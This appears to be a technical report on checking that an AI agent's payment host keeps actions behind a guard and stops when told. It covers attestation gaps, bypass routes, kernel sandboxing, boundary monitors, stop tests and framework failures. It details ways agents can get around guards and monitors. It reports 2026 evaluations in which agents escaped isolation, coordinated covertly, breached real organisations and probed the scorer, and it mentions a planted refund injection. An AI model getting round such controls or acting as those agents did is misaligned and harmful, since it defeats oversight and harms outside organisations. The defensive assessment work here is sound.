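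Proofs and conformance tests can show whether the payment guard, which decides by a fixed table, makes the right decisions. A guard that depends on a classifier needs separate measurements of its accuracy, and attestation adds nothing to them.

In these experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside service that the wrapper contacted over the internet. The TEE's hash covers the instruction to request a verdict from that service, but not the model that produced the verdict. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust such services.

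### What a hash can miss

The hash covers what the TEE loaded at the start. The payment host could have a correct hash and still fail in these ways:

| Omission | Example on the payment host | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration or code loaded later | the guard reads its payment limit from a file in which someone has changed €5,000 to €50,000 | include the file's hash in the signed statement |
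| State changed after measurement | an attacker exploits a memory error to set `stopped` back to false | proofs or tests that exclude such errors |
| An unmeasured agent running beside the guard | the agent runs a script that overwrites the guard's memory | run the agent in a separate environment |
| Another copy of the service without the guard | a second server makes payments with the same key | give the key only to a program with a valid attestation |

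Jin and colleagues' design has the weakness in the third row, because the private agent enters the TEE after the measurement. An agent that could run commands there might bypass the guardrail while the hash stayed correct. They suggest letting the developer load only prompts that contain no executable code.

A security audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing found several such omissions in a real system. The security company Trail of Bits, hired by Meta, spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025, before the service launched. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 findings, eight of them high severity. Phones refused to connect to environments that showed signs of tampering, but some changes left no sign.

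The clearest case involved environment variables, which are settings that a program reads as it starts. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded a file of these settings after the measurement. A malicious employee could have used this file to make the system load additional code that could copy users' messages, and the attestation would still have been valid. Meta now restricts the characters that the settings may contain and rejects dangerous settings by name.

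The tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system were also missing from the hash, and false tables could have given an attacker access to protected memory. Meta added a check on them to the startup process. The statement also contained no random number from the phone, so an attacker who had broken into the environment once and taken its keys could have kept presenting the same statement from a server elsewhere. That server could have run a copy of the service without its protections. Meta fixed this by including a number from each new connection in the statement.

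A hash can also leave out information that affects how a file is used. For private items such as models and prompts, Meta's software hashed the contents of each file in a folder but not the file names. An employee could therefore have renamed files, without changing the folder's hash, so that the system used one of them for something the reviewers had not expected. The audit report's summary lists this fault as resolved, but the detailed entry lists it as unresolved, with Meta relying on code review and access controls for now.

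The auditors also found that nobody outside Meta could rebuild the released binaries from public source code. Meta's developers compiled one startup component by hand and fetched it from internal storage, so a single engineer could have altered it without anyone else noticing. Meta has since introduced automatic builds with records of their origin and says it is working towards reproducible ones. For now, an outside researcher can confirm which binary serves WhatsApp's users but has to study machine code to learn what it does. Hess and colleagues point out that changing a single instruction could be enough to add a back door.

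By launch, Meta had fully resolved 16 of the 28 findings and partly resolved four. It left the other eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity, and gave a reason for each. The reviewers had full access to the source code and to working machines. Someone who saw only the signed statements would have found nothing wrong with them. Trail of Bits thinks that testing with deliberately bad inputs would have caught many of the problems. An assessor can test the payment host this way by changing each file, setting and device that the guard reads, one at a time. After each change, either the hash should differ or the guard should reject the input.

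For a host that runs an AI agent, these inputs include the model and its system prompt. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated a group of organisations whose agents exchange requests. Before an agent acts, a checker compares its model, its tool and a hash of its system prompt with the approved versions. The check reduced the success rate of replacing the model from every trial to none. Without it, the new model did the job and nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap. But the simulation had no signed hardware reports, and in the version released for real use the agent's own host reports what it is running. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host could report the approved model while running another.

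### Physical attacks on the signing hardware

Attestation also depends on the hardware keeping its signing key secret, because anyone who extracts the key can produce valid statements about programs that never ran. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack in which a small device placed between a memory chip and its slot reads the data passing through. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple, and reports that it defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The researchers told SecurityWeek that it also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which depends on Intel's and AMD's technology.

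Neither Intel nor AMD treated this as a fault to correct. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside what the technology is meant to withstand. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

Who can open the machine matters a great deal to an assessor. A supplier that keeps the payment host in its own office has physical access to it, and the assessor is checking that supplier's claims. If the host runs in a large cloud provider's data centre, the supplier would need help from the provider's staff to open it. In Jin and colleagues' system, the cloud provider is Amazon, which also signs the statements, so users have to trust it anyway.

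A forged statement can come from outside the data centre. The WhatsApp auditors found that phones would accept a statement from any genuine AMD processor, including one whose key had been extracted elsewhere. They recommended that Meta admit only processors whose custody it can document, and fit its servers with tamper-evident seals. Meta now publishes a log of authorised machines. The log excludes keys from other machines, but it can't show whether someone with access to Meta's own servers has attached a device to them.

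### Attesting behaviour instead of code

A hash identifies a program without showing what it does, and it changes with every update, even a harmless one. In 2004, Vivek Haldar, Deepak Chandra and Michael Franz proposed semantic remote attestation to address this. The program runs on a trusted virtual machine, a layer of software that can observe it and attest to its properties instead of its exact code. An update that keeps those properties would need no new hash. Later designs extended attestation to how information may flow through a system (PRIMA, 2006), to properties that change during execution (Kil and colleagues, 2009) and to whether a real-time system carried out its mission as planned (ARI, 2023).

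Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, apply the idea to AI agents on scientific computing clusters. Their system, AEGIS, is meant to detect an agent that has valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions, perhaps hidden in a data file. The agent's code is unaltered, so a hash of the code would not reveal the attack. AEGIS gives each agent a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes that its task requires. A probe in the operating system's kernel records the agent's file accesses, network connections and program launches. Every second, a collector signs a bundle of these records and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. If the agent has broken a rule, the verifier can have the cluster slow the agent down, cut off its access to files, suspend it or end it.

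AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in the team's tests, in all three trials of each. The median delay was half a second because the attacks began halfway through the one-second interval, and it rose to five seconds with a ten-second interval. The system raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but by the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%, even if those actions were independent and typical. The team devised the attacks itself, and detection depended on how much the profile and its additional checks covered. In a controlled version of the tests, removing any one of four specialised checks let one attack through, and a profile with only file-path rules detected none.

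On the payment host, a system like AEGIS could detect the script that pays an invoice with its own key, if the profile doesn't allow the agent to contact the payment service. But the payment could pass its commit point within the half-second before detection. Li and colleagues say that AEGIS detects a violation and limits what follows, but doesn't prevent the first step. The worker that retries after a stop might not trigger an alarm, because it is allowed to contact the payment service. To catch this retry, the profile would need a rule that withdraws the permission when the operator presses stop.

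The results also depend on the kernel and collector being trustworthy, which AEGIS assumes. A modified collector could leave the payment out of the bundle and sign the rest. Before relying on the signed bundles, the assessor would need an ordinary hash-based attestation of the kernel and collector that produce them.

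## Checking that no action goes around the guard

A guard can only decide about actions that reach it, and the guard theorems described earlier assume that every action does. The evidence for that assumption has to come from the host, because the guard's proofs, test results and hash would be the same even if the agent could bypass the guard by paying with the key from the configuration file.

The problem grows with the number of ways an agent can act. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may grant access to a code repository. A guard checks the dialog window used for this, but a command-line tool changes the same records without contacting the guard. Zhu and Wang also worked out how different designs would handle 1,732 scenarios across five kinds of interface. A guard on the graphical interface alone gave the right result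 in 576 scenarios (a third), compared with 1,440 for one policy covering all five interfaces. Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios themselves, so the proportions would differ on a real host.

An assessor can check a host in four steps:

1. List the effects that the guard is supposed to control.
2. For each effect, list every credential, interface and process that could cause it.
3. Remove each route or put the guard on it.
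4. Try to cause the effect without the guard, and confirm that the attempt fails.

### Listing the routes

Zhu and Wang start their inventory where an effect becomes final and work backwards to everything that can request it. Starting from the buttons and commands that users see would miss routes that have neither.

For the payment host, the assessor starts with the payment company's service, which accepts requests with a valid key and may also accept a website login or an uploaded payment file. The assessor then looks for every copy of the key, whether in the configuration file, the worker's settings, a second server, backups or programmers' laptops. The payment company can usually supply a list of active keys and users, which may include some that the supplier has forgotten. Finally, the assessor finds out which processes can read each copy, and which of those processes the agent can start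 or influence.

The power to approve payments also belongs on the list. If the agent can send *approve* to the guard, its payments go through the guard without anyone having reviewed them. Khan's SoundGate requires each decision to carry a code computed with a secret key that only the approver's software should hold. In a test, the gate refused forged approvals and rejections and accepted a valid decision. A stolen approval key would defeat this check, so the agent must not be able to read the key either.

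### Does the guard cut every path?

The routes form a graph, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first can make the second act. Suppose the assessor finds four paths from the agent to the payment service:

| Path | What makes it possible |
|---|---|
| agent → guard → worker → payment service | the intended route |
| agent → script → payment service | the key in the configuration file |
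| agent → script → worker → payment service | scripts can add entries to the worker's list of approved payments |
| agent → browser → payment service | a saved login to the payment company's website |

The guard controls payments only if every path from the agent to the payment service passes through it. We can check this by deleting the guard from the graph and finding what the agent can still reach. We mark the agent, then everything that an arrow from a marked item leads to, and repeat until nothing new gets marked. Here the agent leads to the script and the browser, and both lead to the payment service, so the agent can reach the service without passing through the guard.

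The supplier has to close three paths. To close the first script path, it cancels the old key, which the agent may have copied, and gives a new one only to the worker. To close the path through the worker's list, it lets only the guard's user account write to the list. To close the browser path, it deletes the saved login and blocks the payment company's website in the agent's browser. If the assessor now deletes the guard and repeats the marking, the marks stop at the script and the browser. Cancelling the key alone would have left two paths open, including the one through the list, where the worker makes the payment with its own valid key.

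Zhu and Wang include the same check in a formal inventory of 60 routes. These cover 12 kinds of effect, such as deleting a document or granting access, each available through a graphical interface, command line, programming interface, script and tool server. For each route, the inventory records where a request enters, where its effect becomes final and which guard lies between. A program checks that every entry point leads to its effect, and that it no longer does once the guard is deleted.

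They then damaged the inventory in 24 ways, for example by removing a route, connecting a route to the wrong destination or adding an arrow around the guard. The program rejected all 24 versions. It could detect a missing route because the inventory must contain one for every combination of effect and interface, but it would not detect a sixth kind of interface that nobody had thought of.

Zhu and Wang explicitly assume that the inventory corresponds exactly to the routes in the deployed system, so their proofs do not cover a route missing from the inventory. They add that source code searches can miss routes a program creates while running, and records from the payment service cannot show whether another route exists. They recommend combining both kinds of evidence and repeating the inventory whenever someone adds a command, script, tool or destination. Shell access is difficult to include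 because a shell can run almost anything, so they advise replacing it with a fixed set of operations or leaving it outside the guarantee. They tested only their own reference program, which they have not released.

The design also ties each approval to one route. An agent that gets approval for an action in the graphical interface cannot use that approval on the command line, where the default settings may differ. If it tries, the system cancels the approval and the agent must ask again. On the payment host, this would stop an agent from getting approval for an ordinary transfer on a form and then using that approval to run a command that makes urgent transfers by default.

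### Searching code for missing checks

In a large program, the guard is often a function that other code has to call before each sensitive operation. If a programmer forgets the call, the operation goes around the guard. Researchers have been searching the Linux kernel for missing calls for more than 20 years.

Linux Security Modules is a framework of hooks, points at which the kernel calls a security module to decide whether to allow an operation. *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) explains that placing hooks inside the kernel is faster and more secure than checking each request as it enters, but makes it harder to verify that the hooks cover every sensitive operation. The paper's tools observe the kernel as it runs, so they can check only the operations that the test programs trigger.

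The same researchers also tried a method that doesn't run the kernel. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) uses CQUAL, a tool that adds labels to the types in a C program. An object is "unchecked" until a hook authorises its use, and sensitive operations accept only "checked" objects. The tool reports a type error if any path through the code passes an unchecked object to such an operation. The analysis found several potential vulnerabilities in the framework, and the researchers showed that one was exploitable.

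By version 4.18.5, the kernel had 190 of these hooks, as well as older permission checks. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2019) built *PeX* to analyse them all. Kernel code often selects which function to call only while running, so the tool first works out which functions each indirect call could reach. It then infers which permission check belongs to each privileged function and looks for that check on every path to the function. PeX found 36 new errors, of which kernel developers confirmed 14. A later version, *Automatic Permission Check Analysis for Linux Kernel*, reports 45 errors, 17 of them confirmed.

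Somebody has to examine the warnings from such a tool, and most of them may be wrong. In a later comparison on the same kernel, PeX gave 2,088 warnings, of which 14 were real missing checks. A newer method, which also used fuzzing to try to trigger each suspected error in a running kernel, gave 76 warnings. Of these, 22 were real, including all the errors that PeX had found. A reader who had only PeX's results might have concluded that the kernel had no other missing checks.

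The tool CRIX looks for missing checks of any kind, including some unrelated to permissions. It compares similar pieces of code, and if most of them test a value before using it, it flags the ones that don't. *Detecting Missing-Check Bugs via Semantic- and Context-Aware Criticalness and Constraints Inferences* (2019) reports 278 new bugs in Linux, for which maintainers had accepted 151 patches.

These tools compare code with other code because nobody has a complete list of the checks that should exist. *ACMiner* (2019), a study of the Android system software between apps and the kernel, describes the lack of such a list as a general difficulty in the field. Comparison can reveal a check that one function lacks and its neighbours have, but not a check that programmers left out everywhere. Lists made by hand can also miss a lot. The study's partly automated search for permission checks achieved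 a 2,552% improvement over an earlier project's hand-compiled list.

The supplier of the payment host can search the host's code for every call to the payment library and check that the guard's approval comes first. This is practical for a small program, but it can't cover scripts the agent writes after the check. To cover those, the host has to block any route around the guard, whatever the script contains.

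### Making the operating system block other routes

Khan compares several ways to ensure that an agent's tools use a gate:

| Method | How it works | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | each tool calls a short function that asks the gate first | tools that programmers have wrapped | any tool they forget |
| Static checker | a program searches the source code for unwrapped calls | direct calls to functions on a list | calls chosen while the program runs, and code inside other companies' libraries |
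| Network namespace | the kernel gives the tool a private network that contains only the gate | all network traffic from the tool | shared files, local connections between processes, shared memory |
| Kernel filter | the kernel checks the address of each connection or message and allows only the gate | the four kinds of network call that the filter handles | the same as for the network namespace |
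| File and memory restrictions | the kernel refuses calls that write files, open local connections or create shared memory | the channels that the network methods miss | any channel that the operator leaves out of the rules |

The wrapper is only 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs it in a real program takes much more work. If a programmer forgets to wrap a tool, the host fails open. The tool contacts the payment service directly, the payment succeeds and nothing shows that the guard was bypassed. The static checker reduces the number of forgotten wrappers, but any unwrapped tool it misses can still bypass the guard.

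With either network method, the same mistake makes the host fail closed. When the unwrapped tool tries to contact the payment service, the kernel blocks the connection and the tool reports an error. Someone will probably notice the first time they use the tool. The inventory also matters less for that process, because the kernel blocks every destination except the gate, including ones that nobody listed.

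The restriction applies only to processes that the operator has placed under it, so a second server with the same key could still pay. The network methods would also not stop a script from adding a payment to the worker's list, because the script only writes a file. The host needs file restrictions to prevent that. Khan tested these with a stand-in tool that tried to write a file, open a local connection and create shared memory. All three attempts succeeded without the restrictions and failed with them, while the gate still accepted a proper request. If a tool has to save files, the kernel can allow it to write to one folder.

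Khan also repeated the repairs of the five Python frameworks inside private networks. All of them worked, and the kernel blocked an unwrapped tool's outside connection each time. But the tests used scripted plans instead of live AI models. An agent that uses a model over the internet also has to reach the model's provider, so the operator must allow a second destination and decide how much to trust it.

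Khan prefers the kernel filter to a private network on systems that support the filter, because the filter needs no changes to the network. Both methods exist only on Linux, and neither protects a host if an attacker has taken over its kernel.

Every method also needs a rule for when the gate is down. If the wrapper lets the tool continue during an outage, actions can bypass the guard. Khan's wrapper refuses instead. In his tests, it did not perform the action when the gate had never started or when he killed the gate during a session.

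### A monitor at the edge of a virtual machine

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, took another approach: they put the agent and all its tools inside a small virtual machine and checked everything that left it. The virtual machine has three connections to the outside: a shared working folder, the network and the user's terminal. A program on the host handles every file operation in the shared folder, and a proxy decrypts and examines every web request. A tool call and a script the agent just wrote look the same at this boundary, so nobody has to wrap the tools or modify the agent.

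Kairos can release an action, refuse it or defer the decision. While it defers a file change, the change exists only in a temporary layer that the agent can see. A deferred request waits at the proxy. The agent continues with a stand-in reply unless it needs the real answer. A person or a second AI model decides before the action becomes irreversible.

The delay can provide evidence that wasn't available at first. In one example, the agent follows a malicious web guide and installs a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Installing such a script is often legitimate, so Kairos holds the change. The agent saves its code, the script runs and tries to send out a private key, and the policy refuses the request. The second model then discards the script.

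On the payment host, a payment script that used the key from the configuration file would have to send its request through the proxy, which could have a rule blocking all direct contact with the payment service. This boundary covers only the routes out of one virtual machine, so the assessor still has to look for keys and processes elsewhere. For example, if the worker runs outside the virtual machine, its payments do not cross the boundary.

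Hempel and colleagues guarantee that every effect leaving the virtual machine passes the monitor. The guarantee holds only if the machine has no other connection, the host and monitor work correctly, and the model provider does not cooperate with an attacker. Kairos records traffic to the provider but always releases it.

A monitor at this position also has less information about what an action means. It sees a request to an address, whereas a guard inside the agent's software might see "pay invoice 17". Some rules about tools therefore cannot be written at the boundary, and Kairos has to defer those decisions.

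Kairos scans outgoing data for sensitive values but can miss a value that the agent has transformed. If a payment key got out this way, someone could use it to pay from another computer, bypassing the monitor. It is safer to keep the key outside the virtual machine and give it only to the worker.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without protection. When the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have deferred, the agent completed only 42.7%.

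These results show how well Kairos decides, but they don't test whether an action can get around its boundary. AgentDojo only simulates its tools, so Hempel and colleagues passed the tool calls to the monitor through an adapter instead of running them in the virtual machine. They measured only the boundary's effect on speed, which was a delay of about 1.9 milliseconds for each file operation and about 1.2 milliseconds for each web request. An assessor would need separate tests in which something inside the virtual machine tries to get out.

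### Trying a payment without the guard

A failed attempt to bypass the guard is good evidence only if it failed for the right reason. If the payment service is down or the test script contains a typing error, the payment fails on an unprotected host too. The assessor therefore needs three runs, with a test account at the payment company:

| Run | Restriction | Attempt | Result in the payment company's records |
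|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off, on a separate copy of the host | direct payment | the payment appears |
| 2 | on | the same direct payment | no payment appears |
| 3 | on | payment through the guard, with approval | the payment appears |

The first run shows that the attempt can work, and the third shows that the host hasn't lost its connection. Khan's file and memory tests had the same structure. Before testing the rule that limits writing to one folder, he also checked that the kernel enforced such rules at all, since otherwise the test could have passed on a machine that ignored them.

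The assessor should attempt the direct payment from the agent's own process and user account, because an administrator's account may have different access. If the supplier has removed the key from the agent's reach, the assessor should make one attempt without a key and another with a valid test key. The first tests whether the agent can pay with what it has, and the second tests whether the network restriction would still hold if the agent obtained a key.

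*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) assigns this work to an independent verifier, which tests whether access restrictions work instead of taking their configuration as proof. The agent must not be able to change the verifier's criteria or records, and the verifier must check again after any relevant configuration change. Lu notes that such checks can be much easier than understanding the agent. For example, a network rule can block internet access regardless of how the agent plans to do its task, and the verifier can test the rule without knowing that plan.

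The tests cover only the routes somebody thought to try. An agent may try others, because it can make a new plan whenever one fails. Lu points out that if the intended route can't solve a task, access to another service or to the real internet may become useful to the agent.

### Isolation failures in AI evaluations in 2026

AI companies test dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, in environments that are supposed to be isolated. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real organisations during such tests.

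Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its incident report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents were running. They were supposed to be isolated, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

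In this case, the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's own evaluation. An operator should therefore keep its own record of what leaves the test environment, collected where the agents can't alter it. The message board also shows that an inventory of routes for several agents has to include the routes between them. Lu gives the example of a shared software package service, which agents meant to work separately could use to exchange messages.

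According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Trying to reach an outside address before each evaluation can reveal a misconfiguration that a written description of the intended isolation cannot, if the fault leaves that address open.

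Lu lists several failures that the year's incidents revealed, including misconfigured network boundaries, weak authentication, inadequate monitoring, and deception and unexpected coordination by the agents. Lu recommends two layers of containment. Evaluators sometimes relax a safeguard to see what an agent will do, and they should do so only inside an outer boundary that stays in force. The guard, monitor and records belong between the two layers, where the agents can't change them.

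Lu also refers to two government responses: guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate on securing AI testing environments, and joint guidance from three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation. With two layers for the payment host, a supplier testing a new agent with the guard switched off would still block the real payment service at the outer boundary, and would try a direct payment before the test begins to confirm the block.

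## Testing the stop on the running host

A host can still make payments after a stop even if every payment passes through the guard, as the host with the retrying worker does. To detect this, the assessor has to stop the host while it is working and watch what happens outside it.

*Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* (2026), from ConnectOnion, which develops a framework for building agents, shows why the display is poor evidence that a command has stopped. In a test, an operator approved the command `sleep 120`, which does nothing for two minutes, and then pressed stop. The browser showed the command as interrupted, but both the command and the shell that started it were still running. The framework runs each tool on a thread, and Python has no safe way to kill a thread, so on a stop the framework abandons the thread and ignores whatever it later returns. This keeps late results out of the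 agent's conversation but does not stop the processes the tool started.

Killing only the shell could have left its child process running, so the developers changed the tool to start each command in a hosted run in its own process group. A stop now signals the whole group to end and kills it if it is still running after a short grace period. The new test records the process ID of a real child process and checks that the process has ended. An assessor should also test a command that leaves the group by starting its own session, because a signal to the group won't reach it.

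### A stop test for the payment host

1. Choose a harmless effect that somebody else records, such as a one-cent payment through the payment company's test service. Give each payment its own invoice number.
2. Run the job without a stop and confirm that the payment appears. Otherwise a broken connection could look like a successful stop.
3. Run the job again and bring the host to a chosen moment.
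4. Press the button that the operator would use. Record when the screen confirms the stop, on a clock synchronised with the payment company's.
5. Watch the payment company's records for longer than the longest delay in the system. If the worker doubles its waiting time after each failure, the next attempt may be hours away, so shorten the delays on a test copy.
6. Search for anything that could still act.

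The stop button itself needs checking at step 4, because some stop functions only disconnect the user's screen and leave the agent running. According to LangChain's documentation page *StreamStopOptions*, the stop function by default cancels the run on the server and then disconnects. Changing one option makes it only disconnect, so that the user can rejoin the run later. A user on LangChain's forum reported in *How to cancel a run correct !!* that calling the function disconnected the browser while the agent continued on the server.

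The choice of moment at step 3 decides which faults the test can reveal:

| State of the host when the operator presses stop | Correct result | Fault that the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An action awaits approval | no payment, even if an approval arrives later | the stop leaves the held action in place |
| The worker has an approved payment but hasn't sent it | no payment after the screen confirms the stop | the stop doesn't reach the worker |
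| The worker is waiting to retry | no payment after the screen confirms the stop | the retry timer survives |
| The request to the payment service is under way | any payment commits before the screen confirms the stop | the host confirms too early |
| One action awaits approval while another runs in parallel | neither takes effect after the confirmation | the stop covers only one branch |
| The host is idle, and restarts after the stop | no payment | the host forgets the stop when it restarts |

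Pressing stop at random times would rarely hit some of these moments. Suppose the worker is vulnerable for 50 milliseconds in each one-minute cycle. A random stop has one chance in 1,200 of arriving in that interval, and 300 random stops would all miss it about 78% of the time. The tester can instead hold the host at the vulnerable moment, for example by having the test payment service delay its reply.

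### Searching for work that survives

Lu points out that an agent may have started programs, delegated tasks or scheduled actions that continue without it. A search after the stop should cover at least these possibilities:

| What may survive | Example on the payment host | Check after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Process | a script that the agent launched | compare the list of running processes with one made before the run |
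| Delegated task | a request to another agent to pay an invoice | inspect the other agent's queue |
| Schedule | a payment set for midnight | list timers on the host and future payments at the payment company |
| Saved instructions | a note telling the next run to finish the payments | start a new run in the test environment and see what it does |
| Credential | a temporary access token | try to use it from another machine |
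| Reaction to silence | a program that pays all open invoices if the agent stops sending a regular signal | wait longer than the signal's time limit |

Credentials may keep working after the operator has revoked them. Many services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If the agent has a one-hour token for such a service, the operator can't claim that a stop removes the agent's access within five seconds.

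If the operator stopped the agent first, the program that reacts to silence would trigger the payments. Lu's pattern for coordinated shutdown therefore disables any such program before it stops the agent. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over beforehand. The shutdown controller uses records of everything each agent has started or delegated, and of the permissions it used, to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. Agents must not be able to alter these records. If the records are incomplete, the operator may have to stop unrelated work as well.

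Lu gives the final check to the independent verifier, which must be out of reach of both the agent and the stop software. ConnectOnion's browser display wasn't independent in this way, because it showed the framework's decision without checking the processes. In an emergency, the verifier checks after the shutdown to avoid delaying it. A successful check covers only the conditions that the verifier examined, and a shutdown may not undo effects that have already reached another organisation. Before a restart, people should check the configuration and review any saved state that the new run will use. Lu cites joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA on incident plans, and operators who train or evaluate AI systems can include these checks in theirs.

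### Khan's tests of six frameworks

Khan, an independent researcher whose preprint appeared in July 2026, tested the stop and approval features of six agent frameworks. The core tests used a script instead of a language model. The script gave each framework a fixed plan, such as two parallel actions, one of which needed approval, so the results depended only on how the framework carried out the plan. Khan repeated each test in at least three environments and got the same results.

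| Clause | Violated by | Kept by |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK | none |
| Rejection | the same five | none |
| Resume | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK |
| Stop, after a cancellation | all six, in at least one configuration | none in every configuration |
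| Stop, after a timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework | LlamaIndex Workflows, OpenAI Agents SDK, CrewAI |

CrewAI is missing from the first three rows because it asks for human feedback only after an action, so it has no approval gate to test. It also could not save the state needed for the resume test. It met the timeout rule only by reporting the timeout late. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan tested deadlines set by the surrounding program.

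The approval failure comes from how LangGraph schedules parallel work. It runs a workflow in steps, with all the actions in a step running at the same time. A request for approval pauses its own branch, but the operator gets control only when the step ends, so a payment on a parallel branch goes through before the operator can reject it. In one demonstration, a parallel branch sent a real web request 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. According to a reply to gui's forum question, *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, LangGraph's code cancels the branches that are still running when one branch fails with an ordinary error, but not when one pauses.

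Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval gate and up to three effects. All 577 effects scheduled in the same step as the gate occurred during the pause, and none of the other 694 did. Of those 694, 331 were in later steps on parallel branches and 363 came after the gate on its own branch. A developer can therefore predict this failure from the workflow. An assessor who tested only a payment in a later step could repeat the test thousands of times on the same faulty framework without seeing the failure.

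The duplicate payments have a different cause. When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it runs the interrupted part of the workflow again from its beginning. If that part makes a payment and then asks for approval, it makes the payment twice. LangGraph's documentation mentions this behaviour. The three frameworks that passed save the results of completed work and reuse them.

Whether a cancellation works can depend on how a programmer wrote the tool. Python can interrupt an asynchronous function while it waits, and the three frameworks that Khan tested with such functions cancelled them cleanly. Python can't interrupt a thread this way, and the same tool on a worker thread completed its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. In JavaScript, even the asynchronous version completed its effect late, because the language's abort signal only notifies the code, which can keep running.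 Timeouts lead to late effects in the same way. OpenAI's framework prevents one such case by rejecting a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt. An assessor should run the stop test with the tools that the host uses, since a simple stand-in may run differently.

### Would another kind of engine help?

Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal, a workflow engine that records each completed activity so that a workflow can continue after a crash. Temporal passed the resume test. Even after Khan forced it to reconstruct a workflow from its full history, it reused the recorded result instead of repeating the effect.

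The other problems remained. A parallel effect landed while the workflow was waiting for a decision, although Temporal's documentation never suggests that waiting on one branch pauses the others. An activity on a worker thread completed its effect after a cancellation unless it regularly reported back to Temporal, which is how activities receive cancellations. An activity also completed its effect after its deadline had passed. Temporal's documentation says that activities must cooperate in this way, so Khan doesn't count these results as broken promises, but the operator would still face the same late payment. Moving to Temporal would solve the resume problem, but a separate gate would still have to enforce the approval and stop clauses.

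### How often live models trigger the approval failure

The failure requires a plan with parallel actions, so its frequency depends on the model and the task. Khan ran four live models on LangGraph, 300 runs each, using three tasks that had tended to produce such plans. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. A DeepSeek model produced none because it never issued the actions together. Whenever a model issued them together, an action took effect during the pause. With Khan's gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs had this failure.

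The 18% rate applies to tasks chosen to provoke the problem, and everyday exposure appears far lower. On customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 groups of tool calls that included an action needing approval, none of which also contained a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o put two consequential actions in one group in nine of 52 cases, while Claude never did. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, it issued both together in all 500 runs.

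An attacker can also raise the rate. Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket, and GPT-4o issued the refund alongside other actions in 95 of 100 runs. A low rate on ordinary tasks is therefore not a reason to skip the scripted test, which shows what the host will do when a model produces such a plan.

### Responses from maintainers and users

Khan collected 13 public reports of related failures from other people. Five were about parallel pauses, six were about work repeated after a resume, and two were about cancelled work that continued. None described an unapproved parallel action taking effect while an operator was deciding, so the evidence for that failure is Khan's own tests.

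LangGraph's maintainers have acknowledged part of the problem. One of them opened an issue about handling several pauses at once, which was still open as an enhancement when Khan wrote. They had merged a partial fix and closed three related bugs in January 2026. Khan also reported that a crash while LangGraph is saving its progress can make it repeat completed work. Several other developers reproduced the repeated effects on different operating systems, and three proposed code changes would correct the order in which LangGraph saves its data. These reproductions support this finding but do not replicate the comparison of six frameworks. Khan leaves the maintainers to decide which of the measured behaviours are bugs.

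### An agent that agrees to stop

An agent can agree to stop while a script it started earlier keeps running, and a host can kill an agent that refuses. The agent's response to a stop request and the host's behaviour therefore need separate tests.

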